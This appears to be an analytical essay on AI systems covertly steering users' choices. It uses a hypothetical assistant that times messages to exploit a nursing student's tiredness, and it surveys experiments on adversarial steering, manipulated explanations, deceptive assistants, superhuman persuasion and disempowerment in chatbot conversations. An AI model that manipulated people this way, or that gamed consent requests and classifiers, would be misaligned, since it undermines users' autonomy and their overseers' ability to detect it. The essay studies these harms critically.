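C's advantage over A is 0.336 when $q$ is 0.9 but 0.084 when $q$ is 0.6, and C does worse than A when $q$ is below 0.5. The chance of a good outcome never falls below 0.45 under A, but could fall to 0.03 under C. One thing Mara gets in return for A's lower score is protection against a system that has misread her. This protection matters more when one system runs many people's calendars, because it may misread thousands of people in the same way.

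She also gets more influence over the result, since her initial inclination makes much more difference under A than under C. If Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by choosing, then some of the 336 people in a thousand who seem to miss the right option under A had no right option until they chose, so the score overstates A's disadvantage.

The loss would be too high if a mistake would be disastrous, almost any sensible version of the person would agree that it was a mistake, and no open method would work in time. Suppose a confused patient is about to take a second dose of a dangerous drug and ignores every warning. If a system could delay her until a nurse arrived by calling her with a trivial question, it should. Mara's decision meets none of these conditions. Both careers are decent, different versions of her might disagree, and the system has all week to talk to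 her openly.

A designer may also be able to avoid part of the loss. Suppose that on a rested morning, Mara would pick the option her reflective self favours three times out of four, whichever option that was. The chance of an endorsed outcome would be 0.75, slightly more than the 0.74 she gets from the lunch in B. The system would recover more than 60% of the loss by improving the conditions in which she thinks, without selecting her answer.

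### Rules that people can learn

Mara can't see her system's calculations, so she can't easily check that it is indifferent. She could check whether it followed simple rules, such as delivering every job offer at nine on the next working day and never booking a lunch she hasn't asked for. She would then know what to expect, notice any exception, and be able to arrange her week around the rules.

The background rules Yudkowsky imagined for a superintelligence would help people in the same way. By rules, he means how the world behaves, so "people age and grow weaker" is a rule of the present world, and one he would change. The new rules should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time, and people should be able to understand, predict and use them. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he pictures a superintelligence that sets up better rules, fades into the background and disappears once nobody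 needs it.

He explains why in *Free to Optimize*. He once thought it backward for courts to follow precedent, since later judges know more. He changed his mind when he learned that precedent makes the law predictable, so people can sign contracts and make plans knowing the legal consequences. Similarly, people understand that gravity doesn't adjust itself to individuals, so they learn how it works and build aeroplanes rather than pray to it. If a powerful agent decided each case on its merits, people would have reason to plead with it instead.

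One commenter adds that judges who know their decisions will bind later courts have a reason to look for good rules rather than favour the party they find more sympathetic. Binding rules would also help Mara, because a company that had to use the same rule for all its customers couldn't tune the delivery hour to her. Another commenter would rather have unemployment benefit follow fixed rules than let an official decide how much each person deserves, or what payment would improve them.

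A general rule sometimes suits a particular person badly. If Mara has just finished a night shift, nine in the morning is a bad time to reach her. Rules can also outlast the conditions that justified them. Koralus points out that for much of the twentieth century, many employees could safely accept their employer's pension without thinking about it, but this habit served them badly once the financial environment and pension law had changed. He argues that we should judge a default by how it affects people's ability to adapt, as well as by whether it suits them now.

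Another serious objection is that good rules might be too complicated to learn. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* argued that the improvements people want, such as less pointless suffering, only look simple. Applying them might take something like intelligence, and people would then be living under an alien mind whose decisions they couldn't anticipate. The commenter suggested that it might be better for the rules to seem like a person, because people are good at predicting other people. One reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet their decisions look simple to us because we can reason similarly. Another was that people need to understand only the rules, even if the process that produced them is complicated.

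The second reply is right, but a designer who wants people to be able to use the rules will have to accept some that work less well. "Don't send job offers when Mara is tired" is a short rule, but Mara couldn't predict how the system would apply it without understanding how it detects tiredness. She could easily predict the effect of "Don't send job offers after eight", though it will sometimes delay an offer on an evening when she is wide awake. Yudkowsky notes that existing law already fails his standard, since no one person can know all of it, and a commenter on the post proposes that a person should be able to read the whole law in a month.

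A system could also steer people through the rules it chose. If it picked a nine o'clock rule because it predicted that the rule would keep most students in training, it would be steering all the students at once. This seems less bad than C, since everyone could learn the rule and work around it. Still, the people who live under the rules should have some say in choosing them.

### Keeping options open

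A system could help Mara without guessing which career is right for her by making sure she is able to pursue either. Researchers have tried to measure this ability directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, define an agent's *empowerment* as the largest amount of information that its actions can carry about what happens to it later. In symbols, it is

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

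where $A$ is the action, $S'$ is the later state that the agent observes, $I$ is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Someone whose actions make no difference has zero empowerment. An assistant could aim to raise its user's empowerment without knowing anything about the user's goals.

If Mara can reliably bring about either of two careers, her empowerment is 1 bit. If a system blocks 95% of her attempts to leave, her empowerment falls to about 0.027 bits. C changes what she will want to do, but her empowerment under C is still 1 bit, because empowerment measures what a person could do and she could leave if she tried.

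Another problem is that the measure depends on which outcomes the designer counts as different. Cutting an apple into eight pieces gives a person more things to pick up but takes away the option of a whole apple, and the mathematics doesn't determine which matters. If the system measures what a person believes they can do, it may also gain from deceiving them. Telling someone that a lever opens a locked door makes them believe they can leave, whether or not the lever works.

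Keeping options open can also conflict with using them, and people usually want options so that they can eventually take one. An autopilot that maximised a pilot's options might keep hovering when the pilot wanted to land, because an aircraft in the air has more places it can go. If Mara wanted to sign a two-year contract with a hospital, a system with this objective would have a reason to talk her out of it, and would have the same reason the next time she wanted to commit to something.

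Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, proposed a weaker requirement in *Non-Obstruction* (2020). Take a set of goals that a person might have. An AI is *non-obstructive* if, for every goal in the set, someone who had that goal would do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it switched off:

$$V_P(\text{on}) \geq V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in the set.}$$

$V_P$ is how well goal $P$ turns out if the person has that goal and acts as they actually would. Because $V_P$ depends on how the person would actually act, non-obstruction can detect C, although empowerment can't. If Mara began the week more drawn to the other city, she would leave 75% of the time under A but only 7% under C. If we treat A as equivalent to switching the system off, C obstructs the goal of moving.

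Non-obstruction also handles the case of the bankrupt employer better than the dependence test did. The news makes Mara less likely to move, but if her goal is a secure job in the other city, it helps her avoid a job that is about to disappear. This only works if the set of goals includes ones such as "a secure job there" and not just "moving there". Somebody still has to choose the set, and "switched off" is another baseline that may be hard to define once people rely on the system.

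A non-obstructive system needn't prevent Mara from signing the contract, since she could have signed it without the system. But suppose she then decides to stay and asks the system to hide job offers on evenings when she is tired. Hiding them would make moving harder, so a rule against obstructing any goal she might have would forbid the system from helping her keep her own resolution. We could let her remove goals from the rule's protection, but then we would have to know whether the request to remove them was really hers.

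### Disclosure and consent

The simplest way to make a request her own would be for the system to tell her what it is doing and let her accept or refuse. She might still go to the lunch if she knew why the system had booked it, but she would probably leave the message until Wednesday if she knew it had picked Tuesday evening because she would be tired. Disclosure would weaken C much more than B, because C depends on her not knowing.

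Disclosure works less well when there is a lot of it. Koralus argues that the public can't easily hold personalised nudges to account, because people can't compare experiences. People can argue about a warning label that everybody sees, but if an AI nudges each of them differently, they may share only a general notice that it "may contain nudges in the public interest". He thinks such a notice would give people as little control as the cookie banners they click away. To be useful to Mara, a notice would have to explain the particular arrangement in front of her.

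Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it. If Mara has to answer that evening, telling her that she is tired won't make her less tired. A system that predicts her well could also word and time its disclosures to influence her.

Requiring consent has the same weakness. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Mara agrees each time the system asks for permission to use C. If her answers are independent and the system asks ten times, the chance that she agrees at least once is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The system could raise that chance further by asking when it predicts she is most likely to agree. Mara would have consented, but the system would have selected her consent just as C selects her career.

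Koralus worries about a slower version of this. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an AI that helps with most of their decisions may shape the standards by which they later judge whether to keep using it. If Mara renewed her consent after a year of such help, that consent would be weaker evidence than her original consent.

Consent can still help if the system doesn't control how people give it. A fixed rule could set when and how the system asks, and a refusal could hold for several months. Mara's agreement should cover a particular goal and method and lapse after a set time, and she should be able to withdraw it as easily as she gave it. The system should also be indifferent to whether she agrees. If its score rises when she says yes, it has the same reason to steer her consent that it had to steer her career. With these protections, Mara can choose to give up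 some options for a while, which solves the problem that non-obstruction left open.

### Questions that leave the answer open

Koralus thinks people need more from AI than an agreement to leave them alone. People now have to make more decisions than they can handle, and AI may add to the burden. Those who refuse its help may become ineffective, and those who accept it may hand over control of their lives to what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes that AI agents help people inquire, as a philosophy tutor does, instead of leading them to a conclusion.

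His proposal relies on what he calls *erotetic equilibrium*, from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in this state if it would survive an appropriate range of further questions. In his example, someone ordering dinner in a hurry would normally pick fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same meal on reflection. But the delivery app displays a large sign about today's most popular dish, and the person orders that for fear of missing out. The sign removes no options and may be accurate, but the new choice probably wouldn't survive reflection. Mara's decision under C has the same fault if it wouldn't survive the question "Would I still think so tomorrow morning?"

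People need to respond to questions that come up, but they don't have to ask every possible question, which would leave them unable to decide anything. Communities of inquirers gradually work out which questions matter in each field. A good tutor makes sure that students face these questions, but lets them answer differently from the tutor. Koralus argues that a change of mind produced this way is still the student's own, whoever asked the question. For example, someone who thinks that looking at a watch gives them knowledge of the time may be asked about a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. If they change their mind, they do so because of their own judgement about that case.

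Mara's system could ask what she would miss if she left, how she copes with night shifts, and what she would do in the other city on a free Sunday. Answering would take her longer than reading a well-placed reminder, and she might still choose wrongly. But she would have reasons she could state and defend, and she would be better prepared for her next decision.

But a system can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. If it asked only what Mara would miss about nursing, each question might be fair and the result still predictable. Koralus accepts that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and requires the system to aim at the truth. He also says a tutor's own opinion guides which questions come up. In a human tutorial this does limited harm, because the tutor can't foresee how the student will answer. A strong predictor could, and could order the questions to lead Mara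 to the answer it favoured.

The proposal therefore also needs the system to be indifferent to what Mara chooses. It should select questions because they bear on her decision, and should ask the same ones even if it predicts that they will make her leave. Its reward shouldn't depend on how settled her final judgement is, because it could then increase that reward by avoiding questions that would unsettle her. Koralus adds practical requirements, including strong privacy, user control over the system's configuration, and competing suppliers of both agents and sets of questions. Competing suppliers would help Mara get a second opinion from a system that behaves differently.

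### What the law and developers now require

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, under the same harm condition.

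C might meet most of the conditions in the first ban. Choosing an evening because Mara will be tired is arguably a manipulative technique, it makes her decision worse informed, and it often changes the result. The harm condition is harder to meet, because staying in training is probably good for her, and if it turns out to be wrong, she still has a decent career. About 97 people in a thousand would wrongly stay under C, compared with 55 under A, but a court might not regard an unsuitable career as significant harm. The second ban probably doesn't apply either, since ordinary tiredness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities.

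The harm condition therefore leaves most benevolent steering outside the ban. Without the condition, the ban could cover a great deal of ordinary advertising and many useful reminders. The law can also cover harm that builds up over time, which might matter for a system that steered someone for years. But it treats manipulation as a way of causing other harms, so someone whose only complaint is that a system selected her decision would have little basis for a claim.

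Developers' own rules go further in this respect. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their rational agency. It also tells Claude to treat influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. Both rules apply even when the influence is harmless, so together they would exclude C even if staying were right for Mara. The constitution also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and to encourage independent thinking. It allows people to rely on Claude if they would endorse doing so on reflection, but the system may have shaped what they would endorse.

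The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbid a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Their examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. They would clearly prohibit a system from keeping Mara in training because a hospital had paid for it. It is less clear whether they prohibit C, since a defender could say that the agenda is Mara's own, as her reflective self would see it. To cover C, a rule would have to forbid selecting people's choices for them, regardless of whose agenda that served.

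A written rule also has to affect how the system chooses its actions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an incentive does not change an agent's behaviour unless it enters the agent's decision problem, however the designers describe it. If Mara's system has been told to respect her autonomy but still earns a higher score when she stays, we would have to observe when it sends the reminder to find out whether it is following the instruction or maximising the score.

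## Detecting steering in practice

A single reminder that reaches someone on a tired evening is weak evidence of steering, because the timing could be a coincidence. An evaluator has to compare many people's choices with those of similar people whose options and reminders are presented neutrally. The evaluator also needs to know whether people notice the influence, approve of it once they know, and can reverse their choices.

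### A trial for Mara's system

Suppose, with invented counts, that 600 nursing students face Mara's decision and the system's objective favours all of them staying. An evaluator randomly assigns 200 students to each of A, B and C. After they choose, the evaluator asks whether they think anyone arranged their week to influence them. The evaluator then explains what the system did, asks whether they approve, and gives them a month to switch at no cost.

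| Number of students out of 200 who | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose to stay | 110 | 160 | 194 |
| Suspect an attempt to influence them | 16 | 24 | 18 |
| Approve of the method after the explanation | 180 | 140 | 50 |
| Are in training a month later | 110 | 152 | 150 |

C's effect on the first choice is

$$\frac{194}{200} - \frac{110}{200} = 0.97 - 0.55 = 0.42.$$

Some of this difference could be luck, since the groups won't be exactly alike. The standard error, which is how much the result would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the trial, is

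$$\sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.037.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.35 to 0.49, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Students under C are hardly more suspicious than students under A, so few of them can have noticed the timing. Only a quarter approve of the timing once they know about it. A month later, C's effect has fallen to 0.20, slightly less than B's 0.21, so the 17 percentage points that the tired evening added to the effect of the lunch have disappeared. But the students could switch for free. If the job offer had expired in the meantime, the effect of the tired evening would have been permanent.

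Counting how many students stay would be misleading if the system steered them in different directions. Suppose it steers 100 students towards staying and 100 towards leaving, and raises the chance of the favoured choice from 0.55 to 0.97 in each case. On average, $55 + 45 = 100$ students stay without steering and $97 + 3 = 100$ stay with it, although 84 more students choose the option the system favours. The evaluator should therefore record which option the system favours for each student before assigning the groups, and then count how often students choose that option.

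A difference between the groups shows that the system influenced people, but not that it steered them. To check for steering, the evaluator could give the system two versions of a student's messages, differing only in details that reverse its forecast of how she would respond to a late reminder. If the system picks a different hour for each version, the forecast affected its decision. This test needs access to the system but no students, so the evaluator could run it thousands of times.

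### Learning to steer simple choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, an early demonstration, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a model of human behaviour to steer real people. They first trained a neural network to predict people's moves in a simple task. They then trained a second program, the adversary, on this network, because training it on people would have taken far too long. The adversary learned which circumstances led to the moves it was meant to produce.

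In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make one pay more often. It put rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that one. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards, rather than with a group playing under a neutral arrangement.

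The adversary's success depended on how well its model fitted the people it faced. Another adversary, trained on a standard learning algorithm, got that algorithm to choose the target about 73% of the time, but got the model of human players to choose it only 58% of the time.

In the second task, people had to press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones. An adversary with no information about each person's responses changed only the timing of the rare shapes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. A system can therefore steer people to some extent based on how people typically behave, without predicting what each individual will do.

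In the third task, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could pass some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person passed on, and the adversary decided how much to return. One version of the adversary maximised its own earnings. It returned a lot in early rounds to build trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, built with the same method, aimed to equalise the two players' earnings, and it produced a smaller gap than either the selfish version or random play.

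Later researchers studied advice instead of games. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant worked with teams of people for ten rounds without attacking them, then tried to mislead them for fifteen. The 13 teams whose attacker used a model learned from data scored significantly below the scores projected from their early rounds. For the 12 teams whose attacker used a cognitive model, the drop could have been chance. Comparing teams with their own projected scores gives weaker evidence than comparing them with teams the assistant never attacked.

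In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) steered people's decisions by changing how an AI explained its advice. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. An AI gave its own answer and showed how much each piece of information had supposedly contributed to it. Li and Yin trained a model to predict people's decisions, then used it to alter the explanations but not the AI's answers.

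In one experiment, researchers rewrote the explanations to make people's decisions less fair, for example to women or Black defendants. Decisions became less fair on at least one measure in three of the four tasks, and there was weaker evidence of an effect in the fourth. In another experiment, the researchers tried to steer people toward an answer that combined the AI's judgement with people's independent judgement. People became more accurate in every task except spotting toxic text, which they already did well.

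Participants rated the manipulated explanations just as clear, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. Their evidence supports this, but asking participants directly whether anyone had tampered with the explanations would have been a better test. The manipulated explanations also misdescribed how the AI had reached its answer, so this steering, unlike C, involved deception.

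Their model correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of people's yes-or-no decisions, depending on the task. Random guessing would get 50%, and assuming everyone follows the AI's advice would probably do better than that. The model received information only about the case and the AI's advice, not about the person deciding. Modest accuracy about people in general was therefore enough to shift their decisions. A system with years of Mara's messages might do better, but we can't tell from these results how much better.

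### When people believe an AI has predicted them

Telling Mara about a forecast may also influence her. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A always held $1. Participants were told that Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take only B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. No AI made any prediction, and participants were not told how accurate it was supposed to be.

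In the first study, 41 of 100 people gave up the guaranteed dollar when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when they thought a random wheel had filled the box. The effect is 0.15, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.28 by the same calculation as in Mara's trial. A second study of 601 people found a larger difference, with 42% to 45% giving up the dollar in the AI groups and 15% in the random groups.

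In a third study, Naito and Shirado used stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. People chose the equivalent of taking one box in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, 26.7% with an AI's prediction and 36.6% with a human expert's, so the effect is not specific to AI.

Giving up the dollar isn't necessarily irrational. The policy speaker in *Free to Optimize* also takes only the closed box, because people who do so tend to find the money. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, taking one box is associated with average winnings of $3a$, and taking both with $1 + 3(1-a)$. One box has the higher average only if $a$ is above two thirds. Participants in the AI groups put the predictor's accuracy at about 62% on average, and this belief was similar among those who took one box and those who took both. Even by the policy speaker's reasoning, someone with the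 average belief who cares only about average winnings should take both boxes. Naito and Shirado think some people instead felt they should act consistently with what they expected themselves to do.

A fourth study repeated the choice over five rounds and showed people the prediction after each. When the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, more of them began to do so, and its predictions became more accurate even though the system hadn't improved. In the last round, 30.6% still gave up the dollar, twice the share in the random groups of the second study.

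These results complicate the design of Mara's trial. If the system showed students under A that it expected them to stay, some might treat the matter as settled, and A would no longer be neutral. The evaluator should not show students the forecasts until they have chosen. To test whether disclosure protects people, the evaluator would have to tell a separate group about the steering before they choose, without revealing what the system expects them to do.

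### Persuasion in conversation

A system can also influence people by talking to them, and current AI does this better than skilled humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic.

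| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | Advantage of the AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

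Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI did better mainly because it supplied more information. In the first study, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The same limits could make an assistant less persuasive, whatever its aims.

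The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

These experiments measured how strongly an AI can influence people when instructed to persuade them. The AI didn't have to predict each person's response and choose its words accordingly, so the results are only indirect evidence about steering. Participants also knew they were discussing a policy and could argue back, whereas Mara can't argue with the timing of a reminder. But someone who receives 294 words at a time has little chance to check each claim, so even an AI that influences people through information can give them more than they can weigh.

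### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

Experiments show what an AI can do to people, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider someone disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of distortion. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which can cause harm but doesn't have to.

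One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each distortion. It also checked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting following the AI's advice.

| What may be distorted | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
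|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI to judge right and wrong | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These percentages are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

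The AI agreed with what users already suspected more often than it invented falsehoods, which was rare. For value judgements, users typically asked whether they or someone else had behaved badly, and the AI gave a verdict. For actions, the AI often wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users appeared to send unchanged. Some users later regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

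The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when there were signs that they had made a distorted value judgement or acted against their values. Those signs often included regret, whereas users with a false belief usually still held it. This agrees with Williams and colleagues' finding, from simulated users, that immediate approval can reward harmful influence. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

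Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in the conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of conversation people chose to rate had changed.

### Whether a classifier can recognise someone's own values

The classifier mostly detects delegation, which is different from a loss of autonomy. Suppose Mara has decided to stay and asks her assistant every week to handle her job offers and tell her what to reply. The classifier might rate this as moderate potential for distorted action, even if she set up the arrangement on a morning when she was rested and would endorse it on reflection. Under C, she receives an accurate reminder that she didn't ask for. The classifier would probably find no potential for distortion there, because the steering is in the timing of the message.

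Sharma and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They say that deference isn't inherently disempowering, and that their signs of actual distortion probably give a lower bound because people may never return to the conversation to express regret. But even if people did return, regret would be a poor guide to steering, since Mara might feel none after a year of lunches and the classifier would have nothing to detect.

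Even stated values are hard to classify. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 short answers about how people wanted AI to behave. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two humans coding the values in a sample of the answers scored 0.49, and a human and a language model scored about the same on the full set. If coders agree only moderately about values people have written down, a classifier's estimate of whether a decision reflects someone's unstated values deserves less confidence.

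Sharma and colleagues checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all those the human hadn't rated severe. The percentages are therefore better evidence that these patterns exist than of exactly how common they are.

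Because the analysis treats each conversation separately, it could also miss influence that builds up over months. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. Over several months, a chatbot went from praising his poems to promising a publishing contract and sending him to meet an agent who never came. Someone who read only an early conversation might have seen only generous encouragement.

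Benchmarks offer a more controlled way to compare systems. Sharma and colleagues mention HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Sturgeon and others that measures how often an AI assistant's behaviour supports human agency. A test like this scores the assistant's behaviour but doesn't measure its effect on the user. If the test covered only conversations, Mara's system could score well by asking her thoughtful questions about both careers and still time the reminder for Tuesday evening. The test would also have to cover what the system does with her calendar.

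*When AI Persuades* (2026) proposes a measure of harmful manipulation called the trust miscalibration gap, which captures how often people keep trusting an AI's wrong answer when a manipulated explanation supports it. This works when the evaluator knows the right answer. Mara's career choice may not have one, so an evaluator has to look at how she decided.

### What short experiments can show about lasting values

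None of these experiments tested whether a system can steer people towards choices they endorse on reflection. The closest were the fair version of Dezfouli and colleagues' money game and Li and Yin's attempt to make people more accurate. In both, the researchers picked the goal and didn't ask participants whether they approved of the steering once they knew about it.

Mara's trial could test this with a fourth group of 200 students, who decide after a free weekend of rest and conversations that the system has no part in. Suppose 140 of them (70%) stay, compared with 97% under C. If the groups are otherwise alike, at least 27% of the students under C would have chosen differently after such a weekend. The system's own figures imply that only 12.4% of its users end up with an option they would reject on reflection. A different weekend might produce a somewhat different result, but a gap this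 large would be strong evidence that the system was overconfident about what people want.

Experiments in which people choose between coloured squares can show that a machine can find and exploit patterns in their behaviour. They can't show much about values, because the choice has little effect on anyone's life. Ji argues that transformative decisions differ in kind from such tasks. Drawing on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Ji distinguishes *opting*, in which someone confronts a transformative decision as their own, from *drifting* into a new life through circumstance. Someone who drifts may be happy afterwards, so an evaluator who asks only about satisfaction would miss the difference. The evaluator should also ask what alternatives the person considered and whether they realised they were making a major decision.

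Short experiments are also bad at detecting slow changes. In the year of lunches, the weight Mara gives to nursing rises by 0.012 in the first week and by about 0.32 over 52 weeks. Suppose these weights vary between students with a standard deviation of 0.2. An evaluator would need about 4,400 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the first week's change at the usual 5% significance level. After a year, fewer than ten in each group would be enough. A company could run many honest one-week trials and find nothing, even though its system was changing people's values considerably.

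Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, say there is almost no systematic research on how repeatedly handing decisions to language models affects people's ability to deliberate. They also warn that researchers may no longer be able to find people whose behaviour AI hasn't shaped. In a year-long trial, the students under A would probably use other AI systems for career advice. Random assignment would still show how much difference Mara's system made, but not what the students would have come to value without any AI.
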